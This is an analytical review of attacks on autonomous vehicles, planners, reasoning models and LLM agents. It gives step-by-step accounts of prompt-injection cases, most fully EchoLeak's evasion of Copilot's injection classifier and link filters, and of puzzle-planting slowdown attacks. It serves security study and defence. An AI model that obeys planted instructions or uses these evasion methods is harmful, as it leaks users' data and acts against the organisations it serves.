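*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that only make a model fail from attacks that make the whole vehicle break a safety or functional requirement. The search returned 9,748 papers, and 21 on the second kind of attack remained after filtering by venue and relevance.

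In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared how often attacks fool a stop-sign detector with how often they make a car run the sign. They printed full-size stop signs carrying patterns from earlier research, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, and randomly deleted stop-sign detections at the measured rates. The most successful attack fooled its detector in 71% of frames on average, and three others managed 41% to 53%. None of the four made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

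The 71% is an average over nine distance ranges, and the attack did not cause much of it. In the five furthest ranges, beyond 20 metres, the detector could not find the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack had a real effect only within 10 metres, by which time the car had already tracked the sign and started to brake.

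Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the patterns to concentrate on the distances between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where it is too late to brake. The car then ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average. One attack's share of fooled frames rose only from 71% to 88%, but its violations at 25 mph went from none to all ten trials. These results apply to attackers who know which detector the car uses.

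The original finding of zero violations is also less reliable than it looks. In a further test at 35 mph, one of the unimproved attacks still caused no violations when the car braked hard. When the car braked gently, the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Gentle braking has to begin further away, where the attack worked better. The simulation also deleted frames independently of one another, which makes long streaks of misses rarer than they would be on a road. An unimproved T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian led to collisions in 47% of runs.

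Attacks on lane-keeping have been more effective at the system level. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which road patches made to look like dirt caused a car to leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. A lane-keeping system corrects the steering continuously, so an attacker doesn't have to keep anything hidden until the last moment. The paper also calls for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle responds to its sensor data.

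### Four commercial cars

Researchers at the same university, the University of California, Irvine, later tested their signs on commercially available cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented in February 2025, reports the results for four car models from 2023 and 2024, without identifying which car gave which result. All four were from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The cars use a camera to recognise signs and show them to the driver, so an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when it should have.

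Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the tests at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, giving five car-sign pairs. For each pair, they tried three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE), each designed on two public models, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between academic models. Those reported rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and failed on every car, while RP₂ had the lowest, 18.9%, and accounted for one of the two successes. Both successes were against the stop sign on the same model of car.

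Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that the cars store signs they have detected. They displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

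With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. To see the effect, divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rates in them. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

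An attacker is much more likely to plant a false sign than to hide a real one, because planting requires success in only one segment and hiding requires it in all of them. With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, the attacker plants a false sign 97% of the time and hides a real one 3% of the time. For printed signs and the detectors that the attacks were designed for, the formula for hiding a sign lowers the success rate from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB, from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP₂ and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. Both calculations treat the segments as independent, so these lower rates are probably too low.

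Patterns designed on public models often don't transfer to the unknown models inside commercial cars, which is a simpler explanation for the failed attacks than the cars' memory. The car tests also suggest that memory is not the main reason, since the one car without a lasting memory resisted all six attacks on it, while the only car that any attack fooled had one.

The 6.67% figure is not a reliable measure of the danger on the road, for two reasons. At 5 mph a car takes more than 20 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so a car that remembers signs had far more chances to register the sign than it would in traffic. More importantly, the researchers tested only attacks that hide signs. When they tried SIB's false signs on six academic models, the formula for planting gave 64.2%, against 12.4% for hiding. Nobody has run the more worrying test,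 an equally large one of false signs on commercial cars.

### Laser ranging

A laser-ranging sensor, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their echoes. Because light travels at a constant speed, each delay gives a distance, and many thousands of these distances form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. An attacker can send pulses of their own. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that these pulses use the same physical channel as the sensor and do not tamper with its electronics or data links, so the system has little evidence that anything is wrong. False satellite signals work the same way.

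False lidar echoes can add an object that isn't there, and strong interference can drown out the echoes from a real one. Until recently, researchers had done this only in laboratories or against vehicles moving at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a lidar on an approaching car and keeps a laser aimed at it from 110 metres away (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). On a closed test road, a person drove the car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack hid the pedestrian from the detector in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time when the car was between 20 and 40 metres away.

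Some newer lidars mark their pulses to recognise their own echoes. Sato and colleagues designed a second attack for these lidars and report complete success at 60 km/h down to 40 metres, falling to 50% at 20 metres. The 50% rate shows no effect from the attack, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time between 20 and 30 metres even without it. On this evidence, the marking gives real protection at short range, where it matters most.

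In a separate experiment, Autoware drove a small vehicle towards an inflatable car. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short when there was no attack, but hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h when attacked. In another run at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Sato and colleagues showed the sensor attack at high speed and the crash at low speed, but not both together. They argue that a crash at high speed is very likely to be feasible, which seems right for a vehicle that relies on an unprotected lidar. They also concede that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences.

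The software that drove into the inflatable car found obstacles in the point cloud by grouping nearby points with a fixed rule, not a learned model. The exposure is therefore inherited relative to other fixed code that uses lidar, but added relative to a human driver, who does not use lidar and is the realistic alternative to a robotaxi.

Sensor fusion also helps here, because a camera can still show the pedestrian, but it is not a complete defence. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports an attack that places false laser points along the camera's line of sight to a real car, so that both sensors detect a car but the software gets its distance wrong. The physical tests did not fully cover cases where the attacker and the target are both moving. Other researchers have made objects whose shape hides them from the camera and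 the lidar at once.

A cheaper precaution is to detect the interference that hides objects. It leaves a scattered pattern of points that, according to Sato and colleagues, should not be hard to spot. The car could then slow down, as a person would in fog, but this would still let an attacker hold up traffic.

### Is it worth an attacker's trouble?

Stealing a stop sign or dropping a brick from a bridge is an easier way to cause a crash than designing an adversarial pattern, and either works on human drivers too. The research also makes assumptions that real attackers could seldom satisfy. *SLAMSpoof* (2025), which attacks a vehicle's estimate of its own position, assumes a robot that follows a fixed route and relies on lidar alone. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack whose designer would need the victim's own lidar data, and they find that many others fail because of weather, distance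 or difficulty aiming. This is consistent with the small number of documented attacks on systems in operation.

Most of the labour, however, comes before the attack. One skilled person can design a pattern that thousands of others can print. Some attacks need hardly any skill. In a simulator, *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors, with no electronics, to add and remove objects in Autoware's lidar data and cause dangerous driving. A printed sign can also stay in place for weeks. If it fooled 1% of passing cars, it would fool about ten in every thousand, although it might fool nearly all of them or none if they ran the same software in the same light. A few stickers look like vandalism, whereas the next driver would notice a missing stop sign. Sato and colleagues suggest that attackers might want to damage a self-driving service's reputation by making its technology fail in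 public, which throwing bricks would not do as well.

The objection currently holds for cars on public roads, where attacks are rare, most printed patterns fail on commercial vehicles, and a working lidar attack requires expensive equipment. It does not hold for every system with a camera. The power company's image model classifies each insulator from a few photographs, with no tracker to smooth over its errors and no second sensor to check its results. If a pattern painted near a cracked insulator makes the model classify the insulator as intact, the agent files no repair order. The success rates that researchers measure on a model alone, which are a poor guide to attacks on cars, would apply almost unchanged to the drone.

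## Attacks on goals, planning and reasoning

An attacker can target the code that decides what a system does next without tampering with its sensors or perception models. In 2022 researchers showed that two cardboard boxes beside a road could make a self-driving program stop permanently. The program located both boxes correctly, the lane between them was empty, and the planner followed its rules exactly as written. Investigators of such a stop would therefore find no intruder and no misread image.

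### Atkinson's argument

In 2015 Atkinson, a researcher at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, gave a general reason to expect attacks of this kind. The argument starts from the fact that an autonomous system chooses its own next action but can't compare every possible course of action to find the one with the best expected result. There are far too many, some of the relevant facts are missing, and the decision has a deadline.

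Programmers therefore rely on heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually find a good enough answer quickly. For example, a planner might look only a few steps ahead or examine only the routes that seem most direct. Atkinson's next premise is the conjecture that deciding with too little time, information and computing power is a main source of faults that other kinds of automation do not have. The final premise is that an adversary may be able to create the conditions in which such a fault occurs.

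The premises about hard decisions and heuristics are sound. Atkinson overstates the difficulty of NP-hard problems, a large class with no known fast general method, by treating them as if they always took exponential time. But the argument depends only on there being too many possible plans to check before the deadline. The conjecture about the source of the faults is weaker. A planner may also go wrong because an engineer chose a bad safety margin or because it learned from unrepresentative examples, and more computing time would fix neither problem. The final premise needs testing case by case because an attacker may be unable to create the right conditions, and Atkinson's paper reports no experiments.

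### Why a slightly larger problem can take far longer

If a planner considers b possible moves at each step and looks d steps ahead, there are b^d possible sequences of moves, and it has to assess the state at the end of each. Suppose the power company's self-routing drone can assess a million of these states a second and has half a second to choose.

| Moves per step (b) | Steps ahead (d) | States (b^d) | Time needed |
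|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 390,625 | 0.4 seconds |
| 6 | 8 | 1,679,616 | 1.7 seconds |
| 5 | 10 | 9,765,625 | 9.8 seconds |

One more possible move at each step makes the drone's search for a route about four times as long, and two extra steps make the search 25 times as long. An attacker might add steps by tethering a balloon beside a pylon, so that the shortest clear route takes ten steps instead of eight. The balloon is a real obstacle, and the drone's cameras detect it correctly.

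Real planners cope better than this because they do not check every sequence. A*, a widely used method, first explores the routes that look shortest, based on an estimate of the remaining distance. That estimate is often the straight-line distance, so a long dead end pointing towards the goal can waste a lot of the planner's time. Programmers can also set a time limit and use the best plan found so far, but then the attack produces a worse plan instead of a late one. Conventional software has similar weaknesses. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that carefully chosen inputs could slow the lookup tables in ordinary programs so much that the programs fell behind with their normal work.

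Many drones use a different kind of planner, which starts with a rough path and improves it step by step. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, attacked two of these in simulation. Such a planner looks for the path x with the lowest cost, where

cost = w₁ × J₁(x) + w₂ × J₂(x, a).

*J*₁ penalises jerky movement, *J*₂ penalises passing close to obstacles, *a* stands for the obstacles' positions, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each penalty counts. A second drone in the same space is also an obstacle, so its operator controls part of *a*. In some positions, the second drone distorts the cost so that each change the planner makes to the path is tiny or in an unhelpful direction. The planner then needs many more rounds or settles on a bad path.

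In a crowded simulated space, an attacking drone cut the share of flights in which one planner reached its goal safely from 98% to 10%. The other 90% ended in collisions with fixed obstacles, not with the attacker. When the second drone flew in random straight lines instead, the planner still reached its goal in 90% of flights, so the attacker's careful positioning caused most of the harm. However, the attacker had a full map and knew its target's exact position, and the simulation simplified the physics of flight.

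### Atkinson's fault modes

Atkinson conjectures that an adversary could deliberately cause several faults, some of which programmers in 2015 already knew as nuisances.

One attack diverts an autonomous system's attention. The system must detect new events, such as a falling battery level or an unexpected obstacle, and shift computing power to handle them. An attacker who can cause such events can therefore influence how the system uses its resources. This was conjecture in 2015, but experiments have since demonstrated it in language models using planted puzzles.

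Goal conflict occurs when a system cannot satisfy two of its goals or rules at once. No practical method is sure to find every conflict in advance, so planners check where conflicts are likely and miss some. Atkinson's example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has a secret mission and a standing policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, HAL drops the policy and kills the crew. The power company's drone might have an order to photograph every insulator and a standing rule to keep ten metres away from people. An attacker could make the two conflict by standing under a pylon. The cardboard boxes come closest to demonstrating such an attack, although there, unlike in HAL's case, the safety rule overrode the goal of reaching the destination.

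The same experiment shows a system dropping a goal, which Atkinson calls "indifference". A system may conclude that a person's goal is unimportant, irrelevant or beyond its abilities, and then do nothing about it. The self-driving program concluded that its lane was impassable and abandoned the journey.

Overconfident inference happens when a system has little experience of a situation but is still very confident in its conclusions, and so discounts evidence that would correct them. Machine-learning researchers knew this fault well in 2015. The best demonstration that an opponent can exploit it comes from the board game Go, where the program receives the exact position of every stone and so cannot misread the board. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. The researchers trained an opponent that draws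 KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend. The attack worked even when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer then added games of this kind to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), new versions of the attack still won 65% of games against one retrained KataGo and 56% against a later one that searched more deeply. Human players handle these positions easily. This counts against Atkinson's conjecture about the source of the faults, because KataGo's error lies in how it has learned to judge certain shapes, and much more computing time did not remove it.

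The last fault is manipulated belief. A system that forms beliefs about the world has to drop old conclusions when new evidence contradicts them, so it needs a way to decide which evidence to trust. Atkinson worried that an adversary might argue a system out of a true belief if the system justifies its conclusions in dialogue with people, for instance by a false appeal to authority. An adversary who controlled a system's beliefs could then induce any of the goal faults. This was speculation in 2015, when such systems hardly existed, but prompt injection now manipulates language models in a similar way.

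A planner relies on forecasts of how others will move. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that compute a plausible path for another road user that will mislead the planner. An attacker can also tamper with a robot's map. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) put malicious software on a robot that planned its path with A*. The software tried a false obstacle at each point along the path and kept the one that caused the longest detour. In a simulated warehouse, journeys took 36% longer on average. On a real four-legged robot, the delay was about ten seconds in a tunnel and almost nothing at a simple turn. The attack first requires a conventional break-in to the robot's computer. An attacker with that access could also stop the robot, but a slow delivery attracts less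 suspicion.

### Planners that stop for harmless objects

The experiment with the boxes comes from *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which presents PlanFuzz, a program that places objects around a simulated car and looks for cases where the planner gives up a manoeuvre it should complete. The objects must not obstruct the car. Boxes stay outside the lane, for example, and pedestrians show no sign of stepping into the road. PlanFuzz also gives the planner each object's true position and size, so any mistake it finds is in the planner, not in perception.

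Nine flaws have been found in the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven can make the car stop permanently, one can prevent it from ever making a necessary lane change, and one causes emergency braking.

The boxes exploit a simple calculation. Apollo kept 0.4 metres away from any stationary object and treated the lane as blocked if the remaining gap was narrower than the car, which it took to be 2.11 metres wide. A narrow urban lane is 2.7 metres wide, so with a box just outside each edge the calculation gives

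2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres.

The planner therefore stops, although the car would fit between the boxes with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. Autoware's margin was 1.2 metres, so the boxes could stand 80 centimetres outside a lane of the same width. In a simulation of the full Autoware system, the car stopped about ten metres short of the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. They then ran Autoware's planner on the recorded laser data, and it returned a stop decision for every frame.

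Another flaw affects all-way stops, where the first driver to arrive goes first. Apollo kept a list of vehicles that had arrived before it and waited for them to leave. The list included anything on wheels within five metres of the centre of a lane, so two bicycles parked off the road kept the car waiting indefinitely. On many roads, a driver could also prevent Apollo from changing lanes just by following it closely.

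Eight of the nine flaws came from overcautious settings or rules, and one was probably a programming mistake. None came from a shortage of computing time. The results support Atkinson's claim that an adversary can induce planning faults, but not the explanation of where those faults come from. They also concern software that is several years old, and companies that run robotaxis may use different planners. Those planners can get stuck too. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that traffic cones held up for more than ten minutes, even though the car's display showed its surroundings correctly. Remote operators tried to help and made things worse.

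### A security flaw or a safety choice?

There are good reasons to leave cautious margins alone. A collision can kill someone, while a needless stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, and engineers may already have tuned the margins carefully. Caution also protects against some attacks. When Vemprala and Kapoor gave more weight to avoiding obstacles, one planner's success rate in attacked flights rose from 10% to 53%.

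But an attacker can exploit a setting even if it was a sensible safety choice. Safety engineers consider how often a problem will arise by chance, and they may reasonably accept a car that stops needlessly once in a thousand trips. An attacker can choose when and where the car stops. Wan and colleagues point out that this could be on the road outside a fire station or at a motorway exit, where a sudden stop may itself cause a crash.

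Comparing an automated system with a human doing the same task helps show whether autonomy added an exposure. A person standing in the road can halt a robotaxi, but a human driver would stop too, so the exposure is inherited and nobody should want to remove it. The same applies to *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), which places obstacles to block as many as possible of a robot arm's routes to its target. If every route is blocked, a person operating the arm by remote control can't reach the target either. The exposure to the roadside boxes is added relative to a human driver, who would slow down and pass between them.

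Apollo's first stop is reasonable, because a car that is unsure of its clearance should slow down and may have to halt. The permanent stop is a flaw, because after half an hour the boxes have not moved and waiting longer does not make the car safer. Wan and colleagues suggest shrinking the margin as the car slows so that it could creep through, but they warn that this is hard to get right because the safe distance also depends on the vehicle and the road. Another remedy is to limit how long the car waits, but Apollo already had time limits at junctions, and they did not work against the two parked bicycles.

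### Making reasoning models work for longer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers. The more tokens (words or pieces of words) it produces, the longer the answer takes and the more it costs. How much working it writes depends on what it reads, so an attacker who supplies some of that text can make it work for longer.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) makes a model do extra reasoning by hiding puzzles in material the model consults to answer a user's question, such as a web page. The planted text also gives the model a reason to solve the puzzles. The model solves them in its working, which users usually cannot see, and then answers the original question as normal. This form of prompt injection is unusually hard to notice because the answer hardly changes.

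Puzzles that people find easier can work better in this attack. Three models used an average of about 21,000 tokens on a Sudoku, but only about 9,000 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar, Roh and colleagues suggest that long tasks made of many small, checkable steps make a model repeatedly recheck its work. They used a decision problem of this kind for most of their tests. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o1 on five sets of questions.

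| Questions | Working without the attack | Working with the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent facts (FreshQA) | 570 tokens | 7,150 tokens | 13 times |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |
| Locating objects in a story | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times |
| Assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times |

The 46-fold increase is large mainly because the reading questions were so easy. The puzzle brought the total to between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens in all five cases, so it added a similar number of tokens each time. Tailoring the puzzle to the page made a bigger difference. On GPT-5, a basic puzzle multiplied the amount of reasoning on FreshQA questions by 6, while an optimised puzzle tailored to the page's subject multiplied it by 28.

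Kumar, Roh and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable. Under the same attack, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens, while Claude 3.7, from early 2025, used 1,710. However, GPT-5 used about half as many as the older o1. At the price they give for Fable 5, $50 per million tokens, 3,900 tokens cost only about 20 cents per question, but the attack becomes expensive when thousands of people's agents read the same page or one agent reads it repeatedly.

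Coding agents read the same files repeatedly. When a puzzle was planted in a file of instructions for the agent, the amount of reasoning grew by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6. The finished programs still passed all their tests, so a user checking the result would have had no reason to suspect an attack. When the puzzle was in ordinary program code, Claude Code did only 1.1 times as much reasoning, but its other output doubled. Kumar, Roh and colleagues found that agents under attack wrote extra files to solve the puzzles.

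An attacker may also be a customer of the service. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that make other models reason at great length. These questions produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary ones, with an average of about 19,000 reasoning tokens. Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so the company running the model bears the extra cost. In a simulation, malicious requests made up 10% of the total but took up 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle.

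That share is higher than one would expect from the token counts alone. If a malicious request took six or seven times as much computing time as an ordinary one, 10% of requests would use 40% to 44% of the total. A share of 64.3% implies that a malicious request takes about 16 times as much. Part of the gap may arise because each new token takes more work when the text before it is longer, but the share must also depend on the ordinary requests.

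For a robot, slower responses matter more than a higher computing bill. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested models that choose a robot's next action from images and text. They put readable text into road scenes, combining elements such as a calculation, a moral dilemma and a request for a detailed explanation. The most effective text made one model take 6.96 times as long to respond, and printed signs in front of a real camera made responses take up to 4.74 times as long. If a car normally took one second to decide, a sign with that effect would add about 3.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels about 31 metres. A sensible designer would not leave emergency braking to such a model, and the sign would not affect a simple rule that brakes for nearby obstacles.

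Software that screens text for prompt injection is little help against planted puzzles. None of the three products that Kumar, Roh and colleagues tried flagged the attack, presumably because a maths problem looks harmless. Their results for paraphrasing are more encouraging than their conclusion that existing defences are largely ineffective. When another model reworded the page first, the attacked model's reasoning fell to half its normal length for the general-purpose puzzle and rose to only 1.5 times normal for the tailored one. However, the rewording caused some loss of accuracy and takes computing time.

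A limit on tokens is simpler and caps the damage from each request. It isn't enough alone, because a model may reach the limit before it has answered, and Liu and colleagues' simulation already included a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Kumar, Roh and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the user's question, which an attacker who plants text in a web page doesn't control. This would not stop an attacker who writes the question. Against that attacker, a company can limit each account's total computing time or charge for it, although someone with many free accounts could still get round the time limit.

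## Attacks on language models that read instructions and data together

A puzzle planted in a web page makes a reasoning model work longer but hardly changes its answer. Other planted text can change what an agent does. If someone adds a line to an old maintenance note saying that all open repair orders must be cancelled, a power company's agent that reads the note may cancel them using the company's own account. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model takes in instructions and data in the same way.

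### One sequence of tokens

A language model's input is a single sequence of tokens. Ordinary software assembles it by joining the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and any material the agent has fetched. From all of these tokens the model calculates the next one, and it repeats this until it has produced a reply or a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and the inputs to give it. The surrounding software then runs the tool. In symbols,

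action = M(s, u, d),

where s is the developer's instructions, u is the user's request, d is the fetched data and M is the model. The agent needs d to affect the action, since it can't order the right part without reading the notes. But nothing in the calculation limits d to supplying facts. Developers can put markers around d to show where it came from, and AI companies train models to disregard commands that appear there. The markers are only more tokens, though, and training produces a tendency that no software enforces. Truong-Le and colleagues treat this breach of the boundary between instructions and data as the defining feature of prompt injection.

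In the power company's case, the attacker adds a line to a note. When the agent fetches the note while looking up a part number, the line enters the model's input, and the model writes a tool call that cancels the orders. The work system checks the agent's password, which is valid, and cancels the orders without the attacker ever logging in to it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun, in *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, give a similar example with a coding assistant. A user asks the assistant to find and set up a popular project. The project's introductory file contains a line telling AI assistants to download and run a program, and the assistant does so with its command-line tool. They advise treating a language model as an untrusted source of code and having other software check its output before anything runs.

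### Why the cure for database injection doesn't carry over

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting a visitor's input into a command such as "find the customer named ___". A visitor can type punctuation that ends the name early and then a second command, and the database will run both.

Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a gap for the visitor's text, and the database works out what the command means. The program then sends the text separately. Because the structure of the command is already fixed, the database treats the text as a name even if it looks like a command.

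A language model does not settle the meaning of a command before it receives the data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that natural language has no fixed format to check it against, whereas a program can reject a date that contains letters. A deeper difficulty is that an agent has to interpret an email to summarise it, including any requests in it, while a database can store a name without interpreting it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases, and advised developers to limit the harm that a successful injection can do.

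That harm depends on the agent's permissions, a problem older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that also recorded statistics on which language features people used. It had permission to write to the directory that held both these statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, although nobody had intended that. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy".

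An agent with a password is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy", which could be misled into using its own permissions for a user's request. Hardy's remedy was to attach each permission to a particular request, so that the compiler would write the debugging output with the user's permission and the statistics with its own. This is harder with a language model, because once it has processed several people's text together, nobody can tell from a tool call whose instructions produced it.

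### EchoLeak, from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal this material by sending a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's account of the attack.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections. It passed because it read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

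Copilot reads only the material that seems relevant to a question, so the attacker also needed Copilot to select this email. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary workplace subjects, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section. When an employee asked about any of those subjects, Copilot was likely to retrieve one of the sections.

The section then entered the model's input alongside the company's internal documents. Its instructions were to put the most sensitive information from that input in the web address of an image. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but not links written in a less common format.

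When the answer appeared, the employee's browser automatically requested the image, and the request included the secret. The page allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses when asked, and it forwarded the request to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

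Two of the safeguards that failed, the link filter and the list of approved sites, were conventional web software, and a better version of either would have stopped this leak. The language model still added exposure, because a search tool running fixed code would have listed the email among its results and sent nothing to anyone.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies it as AI command injection with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Researchers had used the flaw to leak data, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

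EchoLeak is the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in service without any action by the victim beyond ordinary use. Reddy and Gujral call it the first without that qualification, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024. In that attack, a phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim had to click for the attack to work.

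A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to Gmail. An email with invisible instructions could make the agent search the inbox and send the results to the attacker as part of a web address it visited. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

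Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the common pattern in data theft as a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A designer can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three, without having to recognise the attacker's text. The description doesn't cover attacks with other aims, since an attacker who wants a power company to ignore a cracked insulator doesn't need to get any data out.

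### What each new tool or permission adds

Suppose the repair-order agent at first reads only pylon numbers and the image model's labels, "damaged" and "intact", and drafts orders for an engineer to approve. An outsider cannot insert a sentence into its input. The company then makes the agent more useful, one step at a time.

| Addition | Who can now supply text | What planted text could do |
|---|---|---|
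| Old maintenance notes | Contractors, or anyone with a contractor's password | Put a false repair in a draft |
| Permission to file orders unapproved | Nobody new | Send a crew to a healthy pylon |
| Landowners' emails | Anyone who knows the address | The same, without a password |
| Permission to answer those emails | Nobody new | Send maintenance records to a stranger |
| A flight-scheduling tool from another company | The supplier, through the tool's description | Send drones where an attacker wants them |
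| Notes that the agent saves for itself | Anyone who can influence those notes | Affect decisions on later nights |

All the text enters the same sequence, so a line in any source can lead to the use of any tool. The number of routes from a source to an action is therefore the number of sources that outsiders can write to multiplied by the number of tools that do something consequential. Two such sources and three such tools give six routes. Adding web search as a third source brings the total to nine, so one new feature adds three routes. This count doesn't measure how likely each route is to work, but it explains why an addition that looks harmless can matter.

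*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes seven dimensions of an agent's design along which its attack surface grows. These include how far the designers can trust its inputs, how sensitive its data is, and whether a developer or the model decides the order of the steps. More freedom on any dimension makes the agent more useful but also gives attackers more opportunities. A third-party tool adds to the attack surface in two ways, because the model also reads the tool's description. The supplier can plant an instruction in that description that takes effect through a different tool.

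Kim and colleagues also point out that an attacker can supply false data that contains no instruction. If a maintenance note falsely says that a crew replaced the insulator yesterday, the agent files no order. An engineer could easily believe the same note, so this exposure largely predates the agent.

The company can reverse much of this growth in the attack surface with ordinary permissions. It can let the agent's account file orders but not cancel them. It can also have one agent without tools read landowners' emails and pass only a pylon number and a complaint category, chosen from a list, to a second agent that has the tools. An attacker who emails the first agent can then cause little more than a false complaint about a pylon.

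### Printed signs

Some robots and vehicles now use vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. These models can read signs, so anyone can give them text by placing a printed sign in view of the camera.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested how often such signs change a machine's decisions. The attacker in their experiments can't touch the machine or see inside its model, but knows its task and the developer's instructions, and can query the model beforehand. A program searches for wording and colours that work across several pictures of a scene, because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the camera will be.

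In the physical test, a small robotic car approached a second one that was blocking its way. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign reading "proceed onward" on the blocking car, and 93% with the sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, the corresponding rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. The figures come from photographs taken from the robot's position under varied conditions, and they count wrong commands, not collisions.

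GPT-4o's written explanations show that it detected the obstacle. In one case, it identified a risk of collision from moving forward but concluded from the sign that going ahead was safe. Unlike an attack on perception, this attack did not have to hide the second car.

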